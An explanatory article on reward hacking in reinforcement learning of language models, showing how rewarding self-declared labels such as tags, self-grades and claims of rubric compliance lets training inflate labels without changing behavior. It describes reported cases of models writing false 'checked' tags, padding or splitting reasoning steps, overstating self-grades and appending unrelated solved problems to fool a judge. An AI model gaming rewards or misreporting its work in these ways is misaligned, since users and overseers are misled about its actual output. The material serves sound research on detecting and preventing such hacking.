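# Rewarding declared labels versus actual behavior in reinforcement learning of language models

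## Background: how a model's own label comes to affect its reward

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Sometimes part of the reward depends on a declared label, which is something the model writes about its own answer, such as a tag, a choice of format, a grade, or a sentence stating that the answer meets the requirements. A model can often change this label without changing anything else in the answer.

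Suppose a developer trains a model on arithmetic word problems, and a correct final answer earns 1 point. The developer also wants the model to recheck its work, so the reward adds half a point whenever an answer ends with the tag "checked". Early in training the tag is rare and usually follows some recalculation. Several thousand updates later, nearly every answer has the tag. Recalculation and correct answers are no more common than at the start, but the average reward has risen by almost half a point.

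### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "policy" to mean the model being trained.

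What training tries to raise is the policy's expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $\tau$ for an output drawn from the model, and $R$ for the reward. The direction in which to move the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

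Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. Training samples some outputs, finds for each the change in the weights that would make its tokens more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward. The reward affects the update only through this multiplication, wherever the points came from, so half a point for a tag scales the change as much as half a point for a better answer.

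The points can come from people who compare or rate answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes human feedback as high in quality but resource-intensive and hard to extend across tasks. Much of the field has moved to automated sources, the simplest of which is a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. An answer that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. The checker may compare a number with the known solution, run code against tests, or pass a formal proof to a theorem prover. It usually checks only part of the response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at final answers gives the same reward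 to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess presented with invented reasoning.

No such program exists for a summary or a piece of medical advice. There developers often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the output and scores it, commonly against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

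$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Each criterion $c_k$ has a weight $w_k$, and $s$ is the judge's score on it. For example, a rubric for a question about a drug might give "states the maximum daily dose" a weight of 0.75 and "names the main interaction" a weight of 0.25. If the judge scores each criterion as 0 or 1, an answer that gives only the dose earns 0.75. Some judges score more finely. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge is prompted to give three numbers per criterion: whether the response fulfills the requirement correctly, whether the required content is present at all, and whether the response and the permitted evidence support it. A clearly stated but wrong dose can earn credit for presence while failing on the other two.

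A judge model reads the whole answer, including any statements about the answer itself. It reads a closing line such as "all interactions are covered above" along with the list of interactions, and it might not treat that line as a claim to verify.

### GRPO and the advantage

A raw reward is a poor guide on its own, because 1 point on an easy question means less than 1 point on a hard one. Training methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally earn on that question, and the difference is the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), computes the baseline with a separate value network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the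 same question and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around that mean. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. DeepSeekMath's training run drew 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning models, used 16. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls GRPO a natural default where a checker supplies the reward, since the checker often has nothing to score until the whole answer is finished.

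The earlier arithmetic model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for the tag, and here it produces a group of four answers to one question.

| Answer | Final result | Tag "checked" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | yes | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| 2 | correct | no | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| 3 | wrong | yes | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | wrong | no | 0.0 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.56 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its formula. Correct answers get higher advantages than wrong ones, as the developer wanted. But the tag adds 0.89 to an answer's advantage whether the answer is right or wrong, and the table would be identical if no answer contained any recalculation.

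When a question is too hard for the model, all four answers may be wrong, with only one carrying the tag. The rewards are then 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the tagged answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The wrong, tagged answer gets a stronger push than the correct, tagged answer got in the first group. A smaller bonus does not help, because the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. With a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The size of the bonus matters under that rule, and the tagged answer's advantage would be 0.375 with the large bonus and 0.0075 with the small one. Lambert also notes a drawback of the variant, which is that it gives less weight to hard questions where only one or two answers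 in the group are correct, and the model may have the most to learn from those questions.

Once every answer carries the tag, the bonus raises all the rewards in the group and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels out and no longer encourages anything. *RePO* (2025) observes that if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The bonus still keeps the tag in place, because an answer without the tag would fall below its group's average.

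When the reward depends only on the finished output, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the group of four wrong answers, the update therefore makes both the tag and the faulty arithmetic above it more likely. GRPO clips the benefit from moving an answer's probabilities too far in one update, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. These measures limit how fast and how far the policy moves, but they apply to tags and arguments in the same way.

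### Declared labels, behavior and relabeling

A declared label is anything in a model's output that states what kind of output it is. Behavior is what the output does or contains, judged without relying on the label. In the arithmetic example, the tag is the label, and the behavior is whether the text contains a second pass over the calculation. Relabeling means changing the declared label to gain reward while the behavior stays the same. The model need not intend to deceive, because if tagged answers score higher than untagged ones, the update makes tags more likely regardless of what, if anything, the model represents about its own honesty.

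Relabeling is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the computed reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, as training that shifts the model toward outputs that maximize the computed reward, a proxy for the true objective, but do worse on the true objective itself. Pure relabeling fits that definition only if a false label counts as a harm in itself. It probably should, because a user who sees "checked" and skips their own check is worse off than one who saw no label.

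An honest mistake can look just like relabeling in a single answer. A model may recalculate, miss the error again, and write "checked" above a wrong result, and that label is accurate because the model did check. A model may also misjudge its own work when nothing rewards it for doing so. Distinguishing that case from relabeling requires comparing training runs in which the label affects the reward with runs in which it does not. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made this comparison with two small models that answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. On one-sentence news summaries, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, and by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The first gap is overconfidence, so only the additional 0.37 or so can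 count as a response to the incentive. Africa and Ting call that response wireheading, meaning interference with the measurement itself, and class it as a subset of reward hacking.

Some formats are not labels in this sense, because the format itself is what the developer wants. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge model must return a single JSON object (JSON is a standard text format for structured data) that maps the number of each criterion to true or false. If another program can read the object, the output has fully met the formatting requirement, and there is no further behavior for the format to misrepresent. A valid object can still contain wrong values, because an entry such as "Criterion 3: true" is a claim about the answer under review. The same distinction applies to the paper's rubric preparation, where automatic checks confirm that every criterion appears exactly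 once but do not test whether the descriptions are correct.

Published training runs have rewarded at least five kinds of declared label:

- Structural tags, such as markers around the reasoning or around each step of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model in the DeepSeek-R1 project, earned a format reward for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, at the same weight as the reward for a correct answer.
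- Reasoning modes. Some models can answer after a long written chain of reasoning (thinking mode) or directly (non-thinking mode), and training may pay more for a correct direct answer. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, show an answer that opens with the marker for non-thinking mode and then reasons at length.
- Self-grades and statements of confidence, as in Africa and Ting's experiment.
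- Claims of compliance, addressed in effect to a judge model. In *OPD Before RL* (2026) a model in training increasingly wrote that its responses satisfied the rubric, even where the derivation or explanation that the rubric asked for was missing.
- Reports of one's own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. Here the label that pays may be an unflattering one.

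### Why designers reward labels

Although labels can easily differ from behavior, developers reward them mainly because checking a label takes less computation than judging behavior. One line of code can find a tag in each of the thousands of answers that a training step may produce, with negligible computation. To judge behavior, a judge model has to process the whole answer, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) notes that judging a full rubric takes more requests to the judge as the number of criteria grows. In some fields even a judge is not enough. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) contrasts mathematics and code, where checking takes little computation, with proposals for improving a language model, whose quality can be measured only by training a model and testing it. Its method rewards proposals by their predicted gains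 and runs experiments on a selection of them to keep the predictions accurate.

Labels are also useful after training. The tags in DeepSeek-R1 separate the reasoning from the answer, so people can study the reasoning on its own. The project also required the final answer to a mathematics problem to be in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the checking program could find it. Without some reward for the format, a correct answer in the wrong place could earn nothing. Format rewards are still common enough that *V-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images faithfully, mentions "a standard binary format reward" but leaves it out of the formula for clarity.

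Developers can also choose a label for convenience. Gan and colleagues classify an answer as non-thinking if it begins with the marker that normally closes the reasoning. They prefer this to a dedicated mode marker because it doesn't require changing the model's token vocabulary. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means that the first token the model writes determines both the mode and the extra reward that goes with it.

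### Form and substance

Law and accounting distinguish a transaction's form, which is what the parties call it or how they set it up on paper, from its substance, which is what it does economically. A company short of cash may sell its machinery to a bank and lease it back the same day. The transaction is a sale in form, but the company still uses the machines, holds the bank's money and pays it back over time, much as a borrower would. Like a reward that depends on a model's own label, tax and accounting rules make money depend on categories that the affected party declares. A firm that owes less tax on contractors than on employees has a reason to write "contractor" in the agreement without changing the work. Tax authorities cannot watch all of that work, just as a developer cannot read every answer in a training run, and courts have developed doctrines for when to accept the declared form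 and when to disregard it.

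## Why training changes the label before the behavior

In the arithmetic example, the "checked" tag spread to nearly every answer while recalculation stayed as rare as before. Whether training takes that course depends on what the alternatives cost. Write the reward for an answer as

$$R = c + b\,\ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is 1 if the answer carries the favored label and 0 if not, and $b$ is the bonus for the label.

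### When relabeling pays

Suppose a model does not yet recalculate and answers correctly with probability $p$. Let $f$ be the expected loss in reward from attaching a false label. Let $k$ be the expected loss in reward from recalculating, minus any reward gained from improved correctness.

| Course | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| No recalculation, no tag | $p$ |
| No recalculation, tag (relabeling) | $p + b - f$ |
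| Recalculation, tag | $p + b - k$ |

Relabeling beats honesty when $f < b$, and it beats real change when $f < k$. If $f < b < k$, relabeling is the only way to get a net gain from the bonus.

Extra work counts against a behavior in training only if it lowers the reward. A false label lowers the expected reward by $f$, which is above zero if an audit sometimes catches and penalizes false labels, and zero if a program merely looks for the tag. Recalculation can lower the expected reward by $k$, because it makes some answers run into the length limit and sometimes replaces a right result with a wrong one. If it repairs 4% of answers and ruins 10%, $k$ is 0.06. With a bonus of 0.5, relabeling then gains 0.5, while real change gains 0.44.

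If recalculation repaired 12% instead, $k$ would be −0.02 and real change would earn slightly more than relabeling. But training would still have to find that behavior and detect an advantage of 0.02 among rewards that differ by a whole point between answers. At the other extreme, Africa and Ting prove that when the model's own grade is the entire reward, giving itself the top grade earns more than any honest work that falls short of the maximum reward.

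### When a label carries information

Economists who study signaling work on the converse problem, which is when a reader can learn something from a label. Suppose a true tag costs $t$ and a false one costs $f$. Answers that contain the behavior gain from the tag if $b > t$, and answers that lack it gain if $b > f$. The tag separates the two only if

$$t < b < f$$

and no bonus can satisfy this unless $f$ is larger than $t$. A label on which a reward depends therefore carries information only if it costs more to give falsely than truly. When a program matches a string of characters, both costs are zero, and any positive bonus pays for true and false tags alike. The condition describes where training ends, not where it starts. In the arithmetic example the tag did usually follow some recalculation at first, before the reward had acted on it.

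Some labels are graded, such as a score from 0 to 1. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a model by the economist Navin Kartik in which a true report carries no penalty and the penalty for a false one depends on its distance from the truth, in one version quadratically. If the reward rises by $b$ per unit claimed and the penalty for exaggerating by $d$ is $a d^2$, the exaggeration that maximizes net reward is $d = b/(2a)$, whatever the true value. A reader who knows $a$ and $b$ can subtract this amount to recover the true value. This stops working near the top of the scale, where every true value within $b/(2a)$ of the maximum is reported as the maximum. A reader can't correct a yes-or-no tag this way either.

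Many people dislike lying, which gives them some reason to avoid false reports even without an outside penalty. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) found in an experiment that play moved closer to the truthful outcome when a false report was an explicit lie about the sender's type than when it was worded neutrally, with the same effect on payoffs. A model may start with a similar tendency if its earlier training made false statements improbable, but rewarding the false statement works directly against that tendency.

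### Eight answers to one question

The condition on costs concerns expected reward, but GRPO updates the model according to advantages, which can give a label far more influence than its bonus suggests. The figures below are calculated, not taken from a training run. In this example, the model gives eight answers, two each of correct and tagged (reward 1.5), correct and untagged (1.0), wrong and tagged (0.5), and wrong and untagged (0). This doubles the earlier mixed group of four, so each kind of answer keeps the same advantage. Tagged answers average +0.45 and untagged ones −0.45, while correct answers average +0.89 and wrong ones −0.89. The tag therefore counts half as much as correctness here, in proportion to their rewards of 0.5 and 1.0.

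If all eight answers are correct and four are tagged, the tagged answers get a reward of 1.5 and the others get 1.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 for tagged answers and −1 for the others. As in the earlier group of four wrong answers, the size of the bonus $b$ doesn't affect the advantages, because the tagged answers lie $b/2$ above the mean and the standard deviation is also $b/2$.

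| Bonus $b$ | Tagged answers' average advantage, half the answers correct | Same, all answers correct | Either group, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

A small label bonus therefore gets full strength whenever correctness does not vary within the group. Suppose correctness does not vary for 30% of questions, and half the answers are correct in each of the other groups. With a bonus of 0.01, tagged answers then have an average advantage of about 0.31 over all questions, and correct answers in the mixed groups contribute about 0.70. The tag counts more than two-fifths as much as a correct answer, although the developer meant it to count a hundredth as much. The share of groups where correctness does not vary can also grow during training, as the model learns to answer more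 questions correctly every time.

The four untagged answers in the second group are correct but have an advantage of −1, so the update makes them less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can also happen in groups with some wrong answers when other rewards are added to the correctness reward.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for a bonus based on the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, rather than on tags. They capped the bonus at 0.05 in either direction, while answers that agreed with the majority scored 2 points higher than answers that did not. The bonus could therefore never lift a disagreeing answer above an agreeing one, but in unanimous groups its size had no effect on the advantage. Their software adds a millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only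 for bonuses of about that size. They also use the sample standard deviation, which would turn the ±1 above into about ±0.94. They caution that the size of an update depends on the gradient, the clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as well as on the advantage.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar effect in training a model to recommend items, where the reward was the share of survey respondents who had named the item. When only one item in a group had been named by any respondent, it earned the same advantage whether one of the 40 respondents had named it or all 40 had. One run without a control on length diverged, but another with that control trained normally, so the paper treats this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

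A common precaution is to keep the format reward smaller than the accuracy reward. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) does this "to prevent reward hacking", with groups of eight answers. This stops a well-formatted wrong answer from outranking a correct one in the same group, but it doesn't help when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. That probably matters little in this paper, because its format term penalizes empty reasoning and repetition, which are faults in the text itself.

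Dropping the division by the standard deviation would keep small bonuses small, but the model may then fail to learn what they reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the required format and another for correct calls. After GRPO training, 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although accuracy was nearly the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that training was unstable. The format reward may also have been too weak without the amplification, because it spanned only 1 point while the correctness reward spanned 6.

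Their own method normalizes each reward separately and then applies the weights. A tag with a weight of 0.01 would therefore contribute only ±0.01 in the group where all eight answers are correct. A final rescaling across the whole batch would keep that contribution small, provided correctness varied in enough of the other groups.

### Why the tag comes first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. A tag is a few tokens long, and most models will sometimes write it, but a new way of working takes many coordinated choices. Suppose a training step draws eight answers to each of 512 questions, or 4,096 answers, and 2% of them carry the tag. That gives about 82 tagged examples per step. Suppose also that a useful recheck takes ten suitable moves in a row, such as starting again from the problem statement, choosing a different route and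 comparing the two results, and that the model makes each move with probability 0.3. The full recheck then appears about once in 170,000 answers, or once every 41 training steps. The gap will often be smaller, because real moves are not independent and a partial recheck may catch some errors.

The rarer the tag is, the more strongly GRPO reinforces it when it appears. If only one of eight correct answers is tagged, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, but tagged answers to different questions have little in common except the tag. Across a batch, the updates largely cancel for the other words and add up for the tag.

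The order affects what the model learns later. Once nearly every answer carries the tag, the bonus cancels out, and training can favor a genuine recheck only if rechecking makes answers more likely to be correct.

As part of their general account of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say that training amplifies surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) notes that a format reward may reach its maximum early and then dominate the total. The clearest measurements come from Liu and colleagues' runs on mathematics problems, where a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell. For a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75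 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. These runs show that the easier reward rises first, but they don't show that a false label does, because length is a real property of an answer and not a label.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GRPO, accuracy on the competition problems was 53.3% instead of 50.2%, though the share of answers that were too long rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The same rule would only partly help with a tag. It would remove the bonus from groups in which every answer is wrong, but the advantages in the group of eight correct answers would still be +1 and −1.

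### Hackable proxies

Three older results, one about reward functions and two about contracts, put the problem in more general terms. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards under the two functions. If one function is the true objective and the other a proxy, some change then improves the proxy and harms the objective. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A proxy that pays equally for the attic and the bedroom is safe. One that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

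Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning roughly a policy together with every small variation on it. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions never rank a pair of points in a region in opposite orders, they must rank the whole region identically, unless one is constant. The theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies, since it too contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, exceptions that look useful always exist. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, explains that they come from tiny adjustments to the true reward and will probably not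 help in practice.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Text with a length limit can meet these assumptions if the state is everything written so far. However, a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset need not contain an open set. The theorem therefore does not settle the question for a particular model.

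Any positive bonus $b$ for writing the tag can give a less accurate policy a higher reward than a more accurate one. With a bonus of 0.5, a policy that is right 50% of the time and always writes the tag earns 1.0, while one that is right 60% of the time and never writes it earns 0.6. A small bonus limits the damage in expected reward, because tagging cannot make up for a loss of accuracy greater than $b$, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens that protection.

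Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses a threshold, counting training as reward hacking when the resulting policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, training the arithmetic model, which left its accuracy unchanged, would not be reward hacking unless false tags count as harm.

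### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who pays for measured performance when the job has several parts. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who also ought to encourage curiosity, which no test measures. The worker dislikes risk, knows the pay rule and divides effort in the most profitable way, and pay is a linear function of the measurements. If the scores contain no measurement error, the best rate of pay for them is

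$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values to the employer of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction, calculated from second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If both tasks are worth 1 and the fraction is 0.6, the rate should be 0.4. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 instead, the formula gives −0.2, and any positive payment does harm.

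In another case, the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, as a building contractor's is without attention to detail, and the worker finds effort equally hard on either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, even for a worker who does not mind risk, because any payment for the measured task would draw all effort away from the unmeasured one. The result depends on their assumption that people willingly do some work without incentive pay.

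A tag has no value of its own, so $B_1$ is zero. The formula then supports a positive bonus only if the fraction is negative, meaning that writing the tag makes the real behavior easier. That could be true of a tag that opens a recheck, since the model writes the recheck after it, but a closing tag cannot affect the text above it in the same answer. The analogy is loose because a model has no fixed amount of effort to divide. Under GRPO, however, one reward can still weaken the effect of another. In the mixed group of eight, the 0.5 bonus lowers the average advantage of correct answers from 1 to 0.89.

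### Contracts under costly falsification

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulation of the measurement itself only briefly. Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg had studied it in 1989 in a model of risk-sharing contracts. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) describes this line of work as covering cases where one party reports an outcome that the other cannot verify, and false reports are costly. According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Lacker and Weinberg find the best contracts under which nobody gains by falsifying. They also show that a contract that induces some falsification can do better.

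Lauzier's own model shows why. An entrepreneur can secretly borrow money to inflate the profit that an investor sees. Suppose the true profit is 100, and the contract pays the entrepreneur 10 for a profit of 100 and 130 for a profit of 200. Borrowing the missing 100 costs 110 with interest, so faking the higher profit leaves the entrepreneur with 20 instead of 10. If the contract paid 20 for a profit of 100, the entrepreneur would earn just as much without borrowing and have no reason to fake. When each borrowed unit costs the same, a contract can always remove the temptation this way, and the best contract never lets pay rise faster than the cost of faking.

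When the cost per unit rises with the amount borrowed, the best contract sometimes allows some manipulation, because steep rewards produce enough extra work to make up for the waste. Lauzier also describes a result from a model by Crocker and Slemrod in which small lies cost little. In that model, a contract that prevents all manipulation has to pay the same amount whatever is reported, so it gives no reason to work.

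To rule out falsification, a label bonus $b$ must be no larger than $f$. If a program only searches for the tag, $f$ is zero, so the largest safe bonus is also zero. A developer can raise $f$ by auditing labels, or can accept some false tags if the bonus also produces enough of the real behavior, though it produced none in the arithmetic example.

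## Format tags and step tags checked by a program

A format reward is the simplest case of rewarding a label that is trivial to fake. It is usually a few lines of code that search the model's output for certain strings. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, reproduces one that starts at zero and adds 1 if a given tag occurs exactly once. A "think" tag marks the text inside it as reasoning, but the code never examines that text, so a line of filler earns the same point as a page of algebra.

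### The format reward in DeepSeek-R1

The practice spread with *DeepSeek-R1*. The prompt told DeepSeek-R1-Zero to write its reasoning between "think" tags and its result between "answer" tags, and the model received the format reward described earlier when it did so. The developers required only this structure because they wanted to see how the reasoning would develop if no reward favored particular content. They also did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, having observed that the language model tends to exploit them during large-scale training.

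During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning became much longer. The format score probably didn't cause this, because it is the same for short and long reasoning.

Many later projects copied the design. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes two that used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Besides the tags, they rewarded using each number exactly once and reaching the target, both of which a program can check from the equation itself. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), about a small model that answers questions on videos, added a reward for the length of the text between the "think" tags, up to a maximum. An empty block therefore receives less reward, but padding receives as much as reasoning of the same length.

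Requiring a format marker can also lower a score when the work is sound. *RLAR* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training with any of three learned reward models. The instructions asked for four hash signs before each GSM8K answer and a box around each answer on another benchmark, but the trained models used the box everywhere, which the paper calls "format hacking". The checker could not find the GSM8K answers, so the zero doesn't measure how many were right.

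### Reasoning tags in medical question answering

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addresses two exploits that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, found in models trained on medical exam questions. The reward in that project depended on the correct choice appearing inside the "answer" tags. In one example, about a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the "think" block is labeled as reasoning but contains only the answer, a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. In another, the model works through the options for a patient with abdominal pain but does so outside the "think" tags, so the fault is a missing label rather than a false one.

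Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each:

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A program computes $P_{\text{answer}}$ by converting the "think" block into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity is the penalty. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty that applies when too many words come before the opening "think" tag.

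A correct answer whose "think" block has a similarity of 0.8 to one of the phrases therefore earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A false "think" label now reduces the reward, but giving away the answer still earns more than reasoning at length and getting it wrong. A short block that avoids the listed phrases may receive no penalty.

They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters each on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from a different health benchmark. The table shows the share of responses with either exploit.

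| Model and test | Before training | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other benchmark | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same source | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other benchmark | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, whose accuracy on the first test was also higher with them (40%, against 34% without). They halved Llama's rate on the first test, but on the other benchmark its rate was higher with them and its accuracy was lower (15%, against 20% without).

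The same detectors that set the penalties also measured these rates, so a lower figure could mean more reasoning or just different wording. In a separate comparison by Tarek and Beheshti, the overall rate was 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. Nearly all of the 13% was text in the wrong place. Blocks that gave the answer away made up at most 1%, so the first penalty had little to reduce. Human raters strongly preferred the penalized Llama model's responses, but they compared them with the untrained model's, so their preference doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

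### Step tags

Some reward functions use tags to divide a solution into parts, so the position of the tags affects the reward. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems this way. They first taught it to enclose each step in "step" tags. A judge model without access to the true answers then marked each step correct or incorrect and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used GRPO with 16 solutions per problem and tried several ways of turning the marks into a reward.

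One reward combined the verdict with the share of correct steps:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ the number marked correct, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. During training both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80 the model solved it in 19 steps, and at training step 270 it took 39. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one spends whole steps on remarks such as that 97 is another number in the same base.

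Splitting correct steps raises $k/n$ by diluting the steps that the judge marks wrong. If the judge marks every step correct, $k/n$ is already 1 and splitting has no effect. Suppose a failed solution has ten steps, eight of them correct, for a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the model divides each correct step into three, 24 of 26 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.37, though the mathematics is the same. When all 16 solutions to a problem fail, their rewards differ only in this share, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies even small differences.

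Another reward, adapted from earlier work, had the opposite effect. Each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in its solution, so each step of a correct five-step solution earned 0.2, while a correct solution in a single block earned 1. The model began putting entire solutions into one pair of "step" tags. The judge still tried to divide the block into parts, but it typically marked the first part correct, so the model kept the full reward.

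The five small rewards also add up to 1, but the method normalizes each step's reward against all steps in the group before summing the results from a given step to the end. In a group of two correct solutions with identical text, one split into five steps and one in a single block, the average step reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The single block gets +2.24. Each of the five steps gets −0.45, which adds up to −2.24 for the words in the first step. This component has a weight of 0.2 in the final advantage, and the verdicts cancel out because both solutions are correct. The same opening words therefore become more likely in the single-block solution (+0.45) and less likely in the five-step solution (−0.45), only because of where the tags are.

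The third exploit did not depend on step counts. When the reward was only the judge's verdict and nothing limited the format, the model attempted the given problem, failed, and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the model answered 2.5 to a question about walking speed whose correct answer was 204, then twice multiplied a matrix by a number, and the judge gave the response 1.0. With two versions of the judge, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. With a third version, which gave a verdict without marking the steps of the solution, the collapse came suddenly after about 400 training steps.

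Rahman and colleagues stopped this by multiplying the verdict by a format check. A response earns reward only if it has exactly one "answer" tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A program can verify these conditions completely, so they leave no room for a false label. Rahman and colleagues also mention penalties on steps to counter the other two exploits, but give no formula for these penalties.

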